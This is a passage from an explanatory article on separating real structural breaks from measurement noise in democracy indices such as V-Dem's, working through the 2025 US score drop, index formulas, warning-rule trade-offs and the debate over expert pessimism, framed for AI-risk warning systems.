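# Telling structural breaks from noise in institutional erosion, for use in AI risk warning systems

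## What erosion, noise and structural break mean

Institutional erosion is a decline in the rules and bodies that constrain people in power, such as courts, legislatures, elections and a free press. When it happens in a democracy, political scientists usually call it democratic backsliding. Several research projects try to measure it by scoring each country every year. The largest is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, which turns the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts into indices that run from 0 (least democratic) to 1. Scores change a little from year to year. Some of that change is real and lasting, and some is noise, meaning measurement error or the ordinary ups and downs of politics. Anyone using the scores as a warning has to tell the two apart.

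In March 2026, V-Dem published its figures for 2025, which showed the United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) falling from 0.75 to 0.57, a loss of about a quarter. The LDI combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and the rule of law. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) wrote that democracy was being dismantled at a speed "unprecedented in modern history". Kash Radocha, in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), concluded that liberal democracy in the United States "has indeed vanished". V-Dem's Steering Committee, for which the report's writers do not speak, also called the drop by far the largest in American history, but it gave an uncertainty range for the number and made no forecast. One yearly figure can't show whether the drop is a lasting collapse or a deep dip, because the two look the same in the first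 year.

### Erosion by elected leaders

During the Cold War the typical threat to a democracy was a coup, which *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines as an illegal attempt by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. Another threat was the executive coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once. Both have become rarer. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s but only one among democracies between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

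She calls the form that has spread executive aggrandizement. An elected leader stays in office and weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, each through a legal vote or decree. Her main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In 2004 the government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the state deemed controversial. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

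Almost any one of these steps could pass for ordinary politics. Established democracies routinely change their election and media laws, as Bermeo points out, and it is hard to prove a bad purpose behind a single change. Aggrandizement is therefore harder for a warning system to detect than a coup, which has a clear date. It happens through a long series of small events, many of which have innocent counterparts in other countries.

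The American case doesn't fit this picture neatly. Nord and colleagues class it as executive aggrandizement, yet they find only six countries since 2000 with a larger one-year fall on the LDI, and all six had a military coup or a self-coup. They estimate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a comparable decline in Hungary, and Erdoğan about a decade in Turkey. Aggrandizement is usually slow, but not always, so a warning system tuned only to slow declines could miss some cases.

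Erosion does not always end with a stronger executive. In AAPSS (2024), a special issue from the American Academy of Political and Social Science, Rachel Beatty Riedl and her co-editors identify three routes that do strengthen the executive: capture of the legislature, appeals to voters that bypass other institutions, and outright power grabs. A fourth route, collusion among elites, can erode democracy without concentrating power in the executive, so someone watching only presidents and prime ministers could miss it.

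Scholars also disagree about what counts as erosion. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) reports broad agreement that erosion is incremental, but little agreement beyond that. Scholars differ on whether to count a leader's hostile rhetoric when no institution changes, or a failed coup or failed attempt to overturn an election. Some researchers use the term only when at least two of three areas worsen: competitive elections, full participation by citizens, and accountability of officials. These choices matter because we can judge whether a warning was right only if the event it predicted has been defined.

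In V-Dem's vocabulary, autocratization means that a country is becoming less democratic, whatever its starting point, so a dictatorship can autocratize too. Regime change means that a country moves from democracy to autocracy or back, and a move to autocracy is a breakdown. Nord and colleagues sort countries into four types: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies (which hold multiparty elections, but without enough freedom or fairness), electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The United States moved from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, so it changed type but remained a democracy.

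### Four patterns in a yearly score

Statisticians call a lasting change in the process that produces a series of data a structural break. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, set out the standard model, whose simplest version is

*y*ₜ = *δ*ⱼ + *u*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the score in year *t*, *δ*ⱼ is the level around which the scores vary during stretch *j* of the series, and *u*ₜ is that year's noise. A break is a date at which the level changes. The analyst has to estimate the number of breaks and their dates from the data.

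The invented scores below show four things that can happen over six years. Suppose that the line between democracy and autocracy lies at 0.50.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing dip | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lasting step down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Change of slope | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
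| Crossing into autocracy | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The passing dip and the lasting step down are identical through year 3. In the dip, the underlying level never moved from 0.80 and year 3 had a noise term of −0.10. In the step, the level itself dropped to 0.70. An observer at the end of year 3 has no way to tell these apart from the scores alone, and this was roughly the position of anyone reading the American figures in March 2026. (A dip needn't be a measurement mistake, by the way. It could be a real emergency decree that lapsed the following spring. It is noise in the sense that it tells us little about the years after it.)

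In the change-of-slope row, the score starts losing 0.02 a year, with no single bad year. The model above handles this poorly because it assumes a flat level between breaks. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (Kaddoura, 2026) argues that many economic relationships are better described by a "kink", a date at which the rate of change shifts while the path itself stays continuous. Taking differences twice can locate a kink. The yearly changes in this row are 0, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, so the change in those changes is −0.02 once, at the kink, and zero afterwards.

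A step can be written the same way, as two kinks in a row, with the slope going from zero to steeply negative and then back to zero. Kaddoura points out that a sudden jump and a steep but continuous slide between two data points produce the same data, because nobody observes anything in between. Whether a change counts as abrupt therefore depends partly on how often someone measures it. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December of each year, so a coup in one afternoon and twelve months of steady decrees can both appear as a single step. The comparison between the United States and countries with coups uses annual totals, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of event unfolded alike.

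The bottom row shows a regime change without a structural break. The score falls by 0.02 every year, so the process is the same in year 6 as in year 1, but in year 5 the country is no longer a democracy. A longer series would presumably contain a kink before year 1, when the decline began, but the rate of decline doesn't change when the score crosses the line. The lasting step down has a clear break but no regime change, because 0.70 is still well above the line.

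A country can decline for years without a breakdown, and a breakdown can reverse quickly. Poland began to autocratize in 2015 under the Law and Justice party and began to recover after the 2023 election brought in a new government. Nord and colleagues count it as a democracy throughout, though its level of democracy in 2025 was still below that of 2015. Mauritius fell just below the threshold for democracy in 2023 and was a democracy again in 2025. Zambia became an autocracy by 2013, returned to democracy by 2022, and became an autocracy again in 2025. "Lasting" therefore means that the new process governs the years that follow, not that it is permanent, since almost nothing would meet that standard until long afterwards. How many years it must govern is a judgement call.

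It can also be unclear which side of the line a country is on. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in 2025, but with measurement error the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. A country that drops from 0.51 to 0.49, as in the invented row, may not really have crossed the line.

### False alarms and misses

Given such a series, a warning system either sounds an alarm or doesn't. Comparing that result with what was really happening gives four outcomes.

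| | Lasting erosion under way | No lasting erosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

The invented series show how the choice of rule moves cases between these cells. Suppose the rule is to warn whenever the score falls by 0.05 or more in one year. This rule immediately detects the lasting step down in year 3, but it also gives a false alarm for the passing dip and misses both the change of slope and the crossing into autocracy.

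A different rule warns when the score is at least 0.05 below its level three years earlier. The passing dip no longer triggers a warning. The crossing triggers one in year 4, a year before the score crosses the line, and the change of slope triggers one in year 5. The drawback is detection delay, the time between a break and the moment a method reports it. The step down, visible in year 3, now goes unreported until year 4. A slump that lasted two years and then vanished would still trigger a false alarm.

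Whoever designs the rule has to decide whether to accept more misses or more false alarms. Nord and colleagues deliberately lean towards misses. They set a high bar for listing a country as autocratizing, so that measurement error doesn't put countries on the list wrongly, and they accept that some countries will be added only in hindsight. Their count for 2021 rose after later data came in. This policy is sensible for a scientific record, but it may be wrong for an alarm that somebody must act on in time.

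### Why people concerned with AI risk watch institutions

AI could help a few people seize power, and erosion weakens the checks that might stop them. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, places this among the world's most pressing problems and lists mechanisms that include AI replacing human workers and a self-reinforcing lead in AI development. A companion post, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, leaves open whether it is best to intervene late, when events look like a power grab, or early, when they look like the gradual erosion of checks and balances. That choice exists only for someone who can recognise erosion early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish catastrophe, and that an argument that it leads there has to explain why the available means of correction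 fail. Any such explanation depends largely on the state of courts, legislatures and the press.

The other worry is that erosion may weaken governments' response to dangers from AI itself. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *How AI might impact democracy*, written for a British summit on AI safety, warned that if AI erodes democracy, societies will also lose the power to control longer-term risks from the most advanced systems. An article in Lawfare argues that leaders who do nothing now may have to act later under intense time pressure, without the infrastructure or trust that a good response needs. These are arguments more than evidence, and the Lawfare article also notes that the G7, a group of rich democracies, has scaled back its concern with AI safety in favour of talk about prosperity. Working checks on power may make a careful response to AI more likely, but they don't ensure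 that governments will want to make one.

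## How V-Dem turns expert judgements into scores

Every V-Dem score starts with people choosing from a list of answers. A statistical model then corrects for differences between those people, and a formula combines the results into an index. Each stage affects how quickly a real decline shows up in the published score and how much noise the score contains.

### From a question to a rating

One of V-Dem's questions asks whether citizens are free from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to eliminate opponents. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, use it as their example. Shortened, the possible answers are:

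- 0: killings are systematic, and top leaders typically approve of them
- 1: killings are frequent, and top leaders do little to prevent them
- 2: killings happen occasionally, typically without approval from the top
- 3: there are a few isolated cases, without approval from the top
- 4: there are none

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question, country and year, and that it recruited an average of 5.1 for each country and survey topic for the 2026 release. About 85% of its experts are academics. V-Dem wants at least three of every five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country they rate, and it turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly for their safety and partly because some governments would like to influence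 the ratings. Each expert works alone and states how confident they are in each answer.

A simple average of five experts' answers can be misleading because one expert's "mostly respected" may be another's "somewhat respected". Even if all five answer 3, they may not see the country the same way. An average also gives every expert the same weight, though some are better informed than others.

### The measurement model

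V-Dem instead uses a Bayesian item response model, a type of model familiar from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The model assumes that each country has a true level of, say, freedom from political killings in a given year, on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. An expert perceives this level with some error, then picks the answer whose range contains what she perceived. For one country in one year, the probability that expert *r* gives answer *k* is

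Pr(*y*ᵣ = *k*) = *F*((*τ*ᵣₖ − *z*) / *σ*ᵣ) − *F*((*τ*ᵣₖ₋₁ − *z*) / *σ*ᵣ)

Here *y*ᵣ is the answer expert *r* gives and *z* is the true level. Her thresholds *τ*ᵣₖ₋₁ and *τ*ᵣₖ mark the bottom and top of the range on the hidden scale where she would choose answer *k*. The lowest answer has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. *σ*ᵣ is the typical size of her errors, so a small *σ*ᵣ means a reliable expert. *F* is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point.

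Three invented experts illustrate how thresholds and error sizes affect answers. The table gives each expert's chance of answering 4 when the true level is 1 and after it has fallen to 0.

| Expert | Threshold for answering 4 | Typical error *σ* | Chance of a 4 at *z* = 1 | Chance of a 4 at *z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 66% | 5% |
| Ben | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Carla | 0.8 | 2.0 | 54% | 34% |

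Ana and Ben are equally reliable, but Ben is stricter, so a 4 from her and a 3 from him could reflect the same true level. Carla shares Ana's standards but makes larger errors. If Ana's rating drops below 4, that is strong evidence of a decline, but the same drop from Carla could easily be chance.

The model estimates how strict each expert is (their thresholds) and how careless (the size of their errors) from patterns of agreement and disagreement across all the cases the experts rated. Its estimate of *z* combines a starting guess with an average of the experts' perceptions that gives more weight to reliable experts. The starting guess comes from the experts' average answer, weighted by their stated confidence, and has little enough influence that the data can override it.

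With so few experts, one person can noticeably change the estimate. Suppose every expert has a *σ* of 1, so the starting guess counts for about as much as one extra expert. If one expert out of four lowers her perception by a full unit, the estimate drops by about a fifth of a unit, and by a little more once the starting guess moves too. With six experts, it drops by about a seventh. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge this and note that indices built from many indicators are less sensitive to a single expert. A warning system that tracks single indicators is therefore likely to raise more false alarms than one that tracks indices.

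V-Dem's modellers tried versions that tied each year's estimate to the previous year's, which narrows the uncertainty because countries usually change slowly. But those versions smoothed over sudden changes. For example, Germany's high post-war scores pulled up the estimates for the years of the Holocaust, which every expert had put in the lowest category. The current model has no such link between years, so it doesn't smooth out sudden breaks or one-year blips. Whoever designs the warning system has to dampen the blips.

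When no expert changes an answer over a stretch of years, the model counts the whole stretch as one observation. Experts often rate a period in one go (the software lets them drag a single answer across many years), so thirty identical answers aren't thirty independent judgements. This makes the published uncertainty larger, but the modellers consider overstating uncertainty safer than understating it.

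### Keeping the scale steady across countries and experts

Most experts rate only one country, so two similar countries could look different just because one has stricter experts. V-Dem reduces this problem in three ways. About 12% of its experts are bridge coders, who also rate a second country over many years. Most experts also rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries with no names or dates. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in their ratings reflect differences in their standards. Finally, the model assumes that thresholds vary only modestly, both among experts on the same country and between countries.

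Pemstein and colleagues still can't rule out problems with comparing countries, because the overlap in ratings is small. Comparing a country with its own past is therefore safer than ranking it against others.

Scores can also change over time because the experts change. Many of those who joined after 2012 rated only the years from 2005 onwards, and they may judge a country against recent decades, whereas their predecessors had a whole century in mind. In an alternative version of the model, the Dutch score for freedom from political killings fell in 2013 and 2014, although those were the only years in which all the experts agreed that there were no such killings. A warning system using that version would have raised a false alarm. The starting guess described above removes the problem in that case. V-Dem now also adjusts for the different habits of newer experts, and since 2020 it has asked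 recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 to give them a longer frame of reference.

### What the interval means

For each indicator, V-Dem's statistical model uses the experts' ratings to generate 1,800 plausible values of every score. V-Dem publishes the middle value as its best estimate, along with the narrowest range that holds 68% of the values, which it calls a credible interval. Even if the model is right, the true level has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside that range. The interval widens when there are fewer experts and when they disagree.

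V-Dem says on its website that if the intervals for two scores don't overlap, the difference between them isn't a result of measurement error. Pemstein and colleagues call this a reasonable rule of thumb, but recommend using the plausible values to calculate the probability that a change occurred and how large it was. For an alarm, that probability is more useful than a yes or no. Neither method protects against an error that all the experts share, such as undue pessimism, because agreement narrows the interval whether or not the experts are right.

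### From indicators to indices

V-Dem next groups related indicators and extracts what they have in common, using a technique called factor analysis. The result is a set of components that run from 0 to 1. Two of its indices matter most here. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) combines five components:

EDI = ½ (*O* × *C* × *A* × *S* × *E*) + ½ (*O*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *E*/4)

*O* stands for elected officials, *C* for clean elections, *A* for freedom of association, *S* for suffrage, and *E* for freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. The first half of the formula multiplies the components, so one very low value makes the whole product low. The second half adds them, so a high value on one component can partly make up for a low value on another.

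Coppedge and colleagues justify the mixture with examples. Universal voting rights count for little if elections are fraudulent, which favours multiplying. But adding better reflects cases like Switzerland before 1971, where women couldn't vote in national elections. It was still far less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini, because Swiss people could organise, protest and read independent media. The project's members found no strong reason to prefer either method and gave each half the weight.

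The LDI brings in checks on power:

LDI = 0.25 *P*¹·⁵⁸⁵ + 0.25 *L* + 0.5 *P*¹·⁵⁸⁵ × *L*

*P* is the EDI. *L* is the liberal component, a plain average of three parts: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law together with individual liberty. V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would score 0.5.

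Coppedge and colleagues tried other weightings for the EDI, and the results correlated with the official version at 0.94 to 0.99. The choice of weighting therefore hardly affects how countries rank. But it does affect the average level of the scores, so an alarm tied to a fixed line such as 0.50 depends on the formula.

V-Dem repeats this calculation hundreds of times with different plausible input values, so that the final index reflects the uncertainty in the ratings.

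### The American fall, worked through

V-Dem's Steering Committee estimates that the American LDI fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a 68% interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. The EDI fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.79. By these best estimates, 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year fall on the LDI, or about one in 700, and 163 show a larger fall on the EDI. The largest LDI fall on record was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

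Solving the LDI formula for the liberal component with these figures gives about 0.89 in 2024 and 0.74 in 2025. Nord and colleagues report two of the component's three parts, and the third follows by subtraction. The last column below shows how much each change would have lowered the LDI if everything else had stayed at its 2024 level.

| Input to the LDI | 2024 | 2025 | Effect on the LDI |
|---|---|---|---|
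| Legislative constraints | 0.86 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty (inferred) | 0.91 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| EDI | 0.84 | 0.74 | −0.10 |

(The effects add up to 0.19, slightly more than the actual 0.18, because the losses overlap in the multiplied term. The inputs are rounded, so the last digit is approximate.)

The liberal component and the EDI each account for about half of the fall. That is a little surprising, since so much of the commentary concerns Congress and the courts. The EDI counts so heavily because the formula uses it twice, once alone and once multiplied by *L*.

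The table also shows how much the index dilutes a change in one institution. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the indicator for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the one for executive oversight fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues take this to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal acts by the executive. The legislative component fell by 0.25 in 2025 alone, but this lowered the LDI by only about a fifth as much. A warning system that tracks only the LDI could easily miss the collapse of one check if the others held.

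The dilution is worse in weaker democracies. With an EDI of 0.84, a drop of 0.25 in legislative constraints lowers the LDI by about 0.05. With an EDI of 0.50, the same drop lowers it by only about 0.035, because the liberal component counts for less when electoral democracy is weaker. An alarm that triggers at a fall of 0.05 would catch the first case and miss the second, even though legislative constraints fell by the same amount in both.

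The EDI dropped by 0.10 in a year without a national election. According to V-Dem's Steering Committee, indicators for free expression and the media fell sharply, while the scores for suffrage, freedom of association and the running of elections changed little or not at all. A fall in expression alone can lower the EDI that much. Take these invented but plausible component values: elected officials and suffrage are both 1, clean elections and association are both 0.90, and expression is 0.93. The formula then gives 0.84. If expression alone falls to 0.73, it gives 0.74. Three quarters of that drop comes from the half of the formula that multiplies the components together.

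A rough calculation suggests that measurement error does not explain the American drop, at least for the LDI. If the 2024 scores were as uncertain as the 2025 ones and the errors in the two years were unrelated, the fall in the LDI is about 2.3 times its standard error, which implies a 99% chance that the true level went down. The fall in the EDI is about 1.4 times its standard error, which implies a 92% chance. Both probabilities are probably too low, because largely the same experts rated both years and a strict expert is strict in both, so part of the error cancels out.

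The same uncertainty limits historical comparisons. Nord and colleagues write that American democracy has returned to its 1965 level, while the Steering Committee says it lies within the range of the 1960s and 70s. The Steering Committee's looser comparison is better because the interval is as wide as 0.51 to 0.62.

### Elections count only when they happen

V-Dem's experts rate election-specific matters, such as the extent of fraud, only in years when a country votes, and each rating stays in place until the next election. The American scores for 2025 therefore still reflect the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. They and the Steering Committee both point out that this limited how far the scores could fall in 2025.

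The hidden decline can be large. In the hypothetical American example, where expression has already fallen to 0.73, if the true quality of elections fell from 0.90 to 0.70 the year after a vote, the EDI should fall by another 0.09. Instead, it would stay at 0.74 until the next election and then drop by the full amount at once. A gradual decline between elections would therefore look like a sudden break in an election year, and in a country that votes every five years, detection could be delayed by almost five years.

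For the United States, the first scores that can reflect any change in elections are those for 2026, because of the November midterms. V-Dem normally publishes in March, so they should appear in March 2027. If the EDI drops in those scores, some of the damage may have happened before 2026. If it holds steady, that will be more informative than the lack of movement in 2025, when the election ratings couldn't have changed.

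Changes partway through a year raise a smaller problem of the same kind. V-Dem presents its scores as the situation on 31 December, but Coppedge and colleagues explain that the yearly dataset averages dated changes over the days of the year. If an expert dates a decree to 1 October, only a quarter of the resulting drop appears in that year's score and the rest appears in the next, so a single abrupt change looks like a two-year decline. Anyone who needs precise timing can use V-Dem's separate dataset of dated changes.

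### The past changes too

Every year V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset, back to 1789. New experts join, old ones add ratings, and the modellers adjust their assumptions. For the 2026 release, they changed what the model assumes about thresholds worldwide, though they found that the resulting scores were nearly identical. The American score for 2024 may therefore differ between the 2025 and 2026 releases.

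V-Dem warns on its *Download the data* page that comparing index values between versions can be misleading. Subtracting the 2024 score in the old release from the 2025 score in the new one mixes real change with revision. Both scores have to come from the same release, as they do in the American figures above.

Testing a warning rule on past cases is harder. Suppose a designer runs a rule on the 2011 scores in the 2026 release to see whether it would have caught Hungary's decline early. Those scores include ratings from experts who joined later and knew the outcome, so the rule may appear to detect the decline sooner than it could have at the time. A fair test uses only the release that was available in each year. V-Dem makes this partly possible by keeping older versions in external archives, but there is little such data because complete yearly updates for all countries began only in 2017.

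### How other indices score

Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, has published yearly country reports since the 1970s. According to Baron and colleagues, analysts and experts score political rights and civil liberties, considering practice as well as law. Each country gets a score from 0 to 100 and is labelled free, partly free or not free. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index uses a scale from 0 to 10. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, presents both alongside V-Dem's LDI. It would be sensible for a warning system to do the same, provided that nobody subtracts a score on one scale from a score on another.

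Polity, a long-running academic dataset, scores countries from −10 to 10. *Replicating and extending the UD scores*, a guide to merging such measures, treats this as 21 ordered steps and cuts V-Dem's indices into 20 categories to match. Coarse scales are bad at showing gradual erosion. One Polity step is a twentieth of the scale's range, so a country losing the equivalent of 0.02 a year on V-Dem's scale could decline for two years or more before its Polity score moved. Freedom House's three labels are coarser still, although its 100-point score is not. But small fluctuations cause fewer false alarms on a coarse scale.

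Coppedge and colleagues report that the EDI correlates at 0.85 with Polity and at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights score. These correlations cover all countries and years together, so they include large gaps that any competent index would capture, such as the one between Denmark and North Korea. Agreement on those gaps doesn't guarantee agreement about whether a particular country got worse last year, which is what would help to confirm an alarm.

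## Whether the scores track institutions or the experts' mood

V-Dem's uncertainty intervals narrow when experts agree, whether they are responding to the same facts or sharing the same pessimism. By the early 2020s the average scores of both V-Dem and Freedom House, which rely heavily on judgement, had been slipping for about a decade. In April 2024 the journal PS ran a special issue on whether that decline was real. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, the article that prompted the issue, used indicators anyone could count instead of the ratings.

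### The countable record

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote meets this definition, but V-Dem's question to its experts, "Was the election free and fair?", doesn't. They concentrated on elections because leaders who restrict the press or pack election commissions usually do it to stay in power. If such attacks were spreading and working, ruling parties should be winning more.

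| What they counted | What happened |
|---|---|
| How often the ruling party loses | Rose from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winners' share of votes (presidents) and seats (legislatures) | Fell, so winners dominate less |
| Whether several parties may compete and voters have a choice (0 to 1) | Average rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then held steady |
| Countries with constitutional term limits | Flat in recent decades |
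| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Apart from the jailings, the only indicator that worsened was the share of countries where the executive controls every law-making chamber. It edged up to about 55% around 2010, though it had been above 70% before the 1990s. Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators, excluding the data on journalists, into a single index, which in 2020 was close to its all-time high. When countries are weighted by population, the index starts to drop around 2018, but that drop depends heavily on India and China.

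### How shared gloom could look like decline

To explain the gap between the counts and the ratings, Little and Meng suppose that all experts receive a common shock, such as a surge of news about backsliding. Then

change in average score = real change + change in the shared bias

V-Dem's measurement model corrects for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but it assumes each expert's strictness is constant over time. If all the experts become stricter together, there is no lenient expert to compare them with, and the shift appears as a decline in democracy. Suppose institutions don't change and the true world average is 0.53 in both 2012 and 2022, but the experts' growing pessimism lowers their ratings by 0.03. The published average would fall to 0.50.

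Little and Meng suggest several sources for such a shift. Better communications expose abuses that once went unseen, standards may rise, and people worried about democracy may be the most likely to volunteer as raters. Daniel Treisman has added other psychological biases. In human rights research, Christopher Fariss had already argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses, so raters working from their reports marked countries down for violations that would once have gone unnoticed.

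As evidence, Little and Meng show that mentions of democratic backsliding or erosion in the *New York Times* and in academic work rose steeply in the 2010s. They accept that more coverage may simply reflect more backsliding. The timing also gives their argument little support. V-Dem's reply points out that the number of countries with falling ten-year scores began to grow around 2000, years before academic mentions rose.

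### Tests for gloomy experts

That reply came from Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues, all connected with V-Dem, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They reasoned that a general mood should lower nearly every country's score. Between 2012 and 2022, however, the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. The indicators didn't move together either. Ratings of censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society fell most often, while ratings of vote buying and of the capacity of election authorities fell least often. This is good evidence against a large bias that affects all countries and indicators equally. It doesn't rule out a small one, because a shift of 0.03 would leave most countries inside their intervals and tip only a few borderline cases into the falling group.

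Knutsen and colleagues next check whether V-Dem's experts have revised their old ratings, which they can do each year. An expert who has become more pessimistic might decide that her earlier answers were too generous. Between the 2019 and 2023 releases, fewer than 1.4% of experts changed a score on any of the 23 expert-rated indicators in the EDI, and the changes did not lean pessimistic. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test would miss an expert who applied a harsher standard to 2022 without reopening her 2012 answers, which is the kind of rater Little and Meng worry about. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the measurement model probably couldn't correct for experts who all become stricter together.

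Members of Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly surveys political scientists at American universities, also replied. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) checked whether the most engaged experts were the gloomiest. They did not find that experts who answered the survey often were gloomier. In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly gave it 66 out of 100 on average, those who used Twitter but didn't tweet about it that often gave it 68, and those who didn't use Twitter at all gave it 65.

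In 2023 they asked the same kind of question about V-Dem. Experts whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries scored 12 of 13 countries higher than uninvited experts did. Experts willing to work for V-Dem scored all 13 higher than those who were unwilling. So V-Dem doesn't seem to recruit pessimists, at least in the United States.

But these comparisons are between groups of experts at a single moment. If the whole profession has become gloomier, the differences between groups stay the same, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison with the public only partly avoids this problem, because the public follows the news too. Since 2017 experts have consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public has, and the gap was widest in mid-2023.

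The most direct test came a year later, when *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those rating countries in 2024. Of these, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. To find out whether this pessimism affected how they rated their own countries, the survey randomly assigned about half of them to answer the question about the world first. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), those experts rated their own country's trend at 0.31 and the others rated theirs at 0.35, a difference that is not statistically significant.

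The experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurant quality. Those who had just been prompted to think about global democracy gave it 0.63, against 0.71 for the rest, a significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that the prompt can worsen people's mood without affecting judgements in their own field. That may be right, but the confidence interval for the democracy question runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so it easily includes a drop of 0.08, the size of the restaurant effect. One survey question is also a much weaker prompt than ten years of headlines.

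The same paper compares these opinions with the ratings the experts had given V-Dem. Among experts rating the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world had lowered their ratings somewhat more since 2012. The researchers then simulated two panels, one with the real mix of views and one just as optimistic as the real one is pessimistic. On a scale where −1 means a fall from the best answer to the worst, the typical predicted change was −0.03 for the real panel and +0.04 for the optimistic one. They call the effect minor, and it is minor for a single country in serious trouble, because one step on a five-point question is worth 0.25.

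The difference is not minor for the world average, which changed by only −0.03 in the same ratings. If pessimism caused the whole difference, an optimistic panel would have recorded a slight global rise instead of a slight decline. Nobody has shown that it did. Causation could also run the other way, because experts who see their own country declining may assume that the world is declining too.

### Rebuilding the scores without the experts

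In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and two colleagues tried to estimate what the scores would have been had the raters' standards stayed fixed. Two of the four also signed V-Dem's reply. The team trained a random forest, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the published scores from 26 easily observed facts about each country, such as vote shares, turnover and whether elections happen on schedule. They trained it on data from before 2000, when few people talked of backsliding, then used it to predict scores for later years from the facts alone. The table gives world averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

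| | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI, published | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem's EDI, predicted | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

The predicted EDI falls only after 2017, by only about 0.01. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" describes this century to date better than backsliding does. By 2022, the published EDI is 0.048 lower than the prediction, the largest gap in the series. Most of the earlier gaps are within the method's margin of error.

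Freedom House's gap is more than twice as wide and starts around 2006. In that year's edition, it reworded several questions and went from 14 analysts to 23, which may have changed how it turned facts into scores. A change in procedure can therefore look like a structural break in politics, so anyone using such a series in a warning system needs a record of when the procedure changed.

The EDI gap comes largely from a handful of countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey, where the predictions are much higher than the published scores. Experts may have scored these countries too harshly, but that is hard to believe for Hungary, because Little and Meng say that backsliding has occurred there. In Hungary, at least, the countable facts don't seem to reflect it.

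### What the counts miss

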